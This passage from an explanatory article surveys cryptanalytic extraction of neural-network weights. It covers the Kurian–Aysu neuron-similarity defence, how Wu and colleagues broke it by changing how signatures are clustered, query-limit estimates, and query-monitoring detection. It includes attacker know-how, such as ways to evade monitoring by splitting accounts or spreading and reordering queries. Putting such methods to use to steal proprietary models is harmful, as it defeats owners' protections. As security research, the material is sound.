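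total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of squared differences between neurons' weights in the same layer)

A larger λ makes the neurons more alike but may reduce accuracy. The owner can apply the penalty to the first layer alone, because an attacker who can't recover that layer can't continue to the next. The defence adds no work when the network answers queries.

Kurian and Aysu tested 13 networks, six trained on random data and seven on MNIST. They report that the attack extracted the unprotected versions in 14 minutes to four hours but did not extract the protected ones within 48 hours. With the protection, accuracy on the MNIST networks changed by −0.92% to +0.83%. The extraction times probably cover only the first layer, since the parameter counts listed beside them match that layer alone. For a 784-input network with eight layers of 16 neurons, they list about three hours, but Foerster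 and colleagues had not fully recovered the fourth layer of such a network after 36 hours.

The defence relies on similar neurons switching together, so that the change in gradient mixes their weights. This fails when the neurons have the same input weights and bias. Suppose a second neuron matches h₁ in both but has output weight 1. Crossing their shared boundary changes the gradient by 2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (1, 2) = (3, 6), which has the same ratio as the input weights. The attacker records the pair as one neuron with output weight 3, which computes exactly the same function as the pair.

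A near-twin could cause more trouble. Suppose its weights are (1.01, 2), its bias is −2 and its output weight is −2. If it and h₁ switch in the same step, the gradient changes by (2, 4) − (2.02, 4) = (−0.02, 0), which resembles neither neuron's weights. But at (1, 0.5), h₁'s sum is zero and the twin's is 0.01, so a step of 0.001 switches only h₁. An attacker with precise outputs can take such a step, but one with rounded outputs may not be able to. The defence might therefore work better with rounding, but these studies did not test the combination.

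Kurian and Aysu also estimate an attack's chance of success from the share of random inputs that lie between two neurons' boundaries. For one network, this estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. But an attacker doesn't need a random input to land there, because the search for critical points leads directly to each boundary, and a short enough step then separates the neurons.

### How the defence broke

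In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues defeated the defence's protection of the first layer in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. "TraintoDefend" is their name for the NC State scheme, for which they cite Kurian and Aysu's paper. They attacked the networks released with that paper.

They first checked whether similar neurons switch together. They took steps in 1,571 directions around critical points in six protected networks and counted how often a step switched more than one first-layer neuron. This never happened with steps of about 0.00003 or shorter, and it happened in at most 3.4% of cases with steps of 0.001. The attack was therefore measuring individual neurons correctly, and something later in the process was failing.

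The original program failed when grouping the measurements. After putting two signatures on the same scale, it counts how many of their weights agree. For a network with 784 inputs, ten agreeing weights are enough to group the signatures together, even if the other 774 differ. Ordinary neurons rarely agree that often by accident, but the defence makes such matches common, and one false match joins two whole groups. In the protected networks with two hidden layers, the program put every first-layer neuron into one group. It made no such mistakes in the unprotected versions.

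Wu and colleagues replaced the count of matching weights with a comparison of all the shared weights. For example, the signatures (1, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 2, 3) agree in three of their four weights if the second is halved, so a rule that requires only three matches would merge them. The new rule scales the whole second signature to bring it as close as possible to the first. The best scale here is 0.64, which still leaves a difference of 33% of the first signature's length, so the rule does not merge them. It also requires the biases to agree at the same scale, which separates neurons with parallel boundaries.

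This change raised first-layer signature recovery from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with a relative error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. Recovery took 27 to 200 critical points, or three to four per neuron. The defended networks were therefore about as exposed as before, and the 48-hour failures came from a weakness in one program.

The experiments did not find the signs or fully recover any network. Foerster and colleagues found that similar neurons make the neuron wiggle less reliable. But these networks have far more inputs than first-layer neurons, so an attacker could probably find the signs by solving linear equations, at least with precise outputs. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Aysu predicted that people would eventually find a way around such measures, and they did about a year later.

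### Restricting access

Researchers found that recovering LeNet-5's convolutional layers took about 13 times as many queries when the network returned only labels, a restriction that once looked like a defence.

Query limits are harder to assess. Noman and colleagues suggest combining them with rounding because their adapted attack needs so many queries, but they did not test this. Wu and colleagues exclude query limits, filtering and monitoring from their study. Published query counts still give a rough idea of the effect of a limit. The table assumes a limit of 100,000 queries a day.

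| Target | Queries | Time under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer block with a million parameters, 256 outputs per query | 268,000 | 3 days |
| 784-128-1 network, raw output | 3 million | 30 days |
| Reduced LeNet-5, raw outputs | 211 million | 6 years |
| MNIST network with eight layers of eight neurons, raw outputs | 300 million | 8 years |
| LeNet-5's convolutional layers, labels only | 2.1 billion | 57 years |

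The largest target takes the least time because each answer contains so many numbers. A limit that seems safe for one type of network may therefore be useless for another. Attackers can also divide the queries among several accounts, and better methods, such as Duan and Tang's screening, reduce the number of queries needed.

A service could try to detect these attacks from their unusual queries. The 2020 attack sends well over a thousand inputs around one critical point, many of them differing in a single pixel by a tiny amount, and its inputs needn't resemble real images. An attacker could try to hide such clusters by mixing up the order of the queries, spreading them over time or taking longer steps. A test of such a detector would have to include an attacker who knows how it works and count how many honest users it blocks.

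If a service accepts only ordinary image files, an attacker can usually set each pixel value to one of only 256 levels, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range, about 0.004. Unlike output rounding, this limit makes bisection less precise. Most published attacks assume that the attacker can send any real numbers, so their results don't show how much the limit would protect a network.

### Removing information or raising the cost

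A defence removes information if different sets of weights give the same answers to every query the service accepts. An attacker then can't tell which set is the true one, but any of these sets would copy the service perfectly. For example, the owner of a service that returns only labels can keep the exact class scores secret but can't prevent someone from copying the labels.

To prevent a working copy, the owner has to make copying take more queries or computing than an attacker can manage. This kind of protection can be strong. Block ciphers rely on it too, since a few messages and their encrypted versions are generally enough to determine the key, but finding it would take an impossible amount of computing. The strength of the protection depends on how fast the attacker's work grows. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, while rounding and label-only access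 have so far multiplied the attacker's queries by roughly ten to a hundred. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that an attack on their protected networks still takes polynomial time and that the defence "does not improve the theoretical security".

Ito and colleagues found that deep networks contain neurons that rarely switch. These neurons come closest to providing exponential protection, but an attacker who accepts rare errors can work around them.
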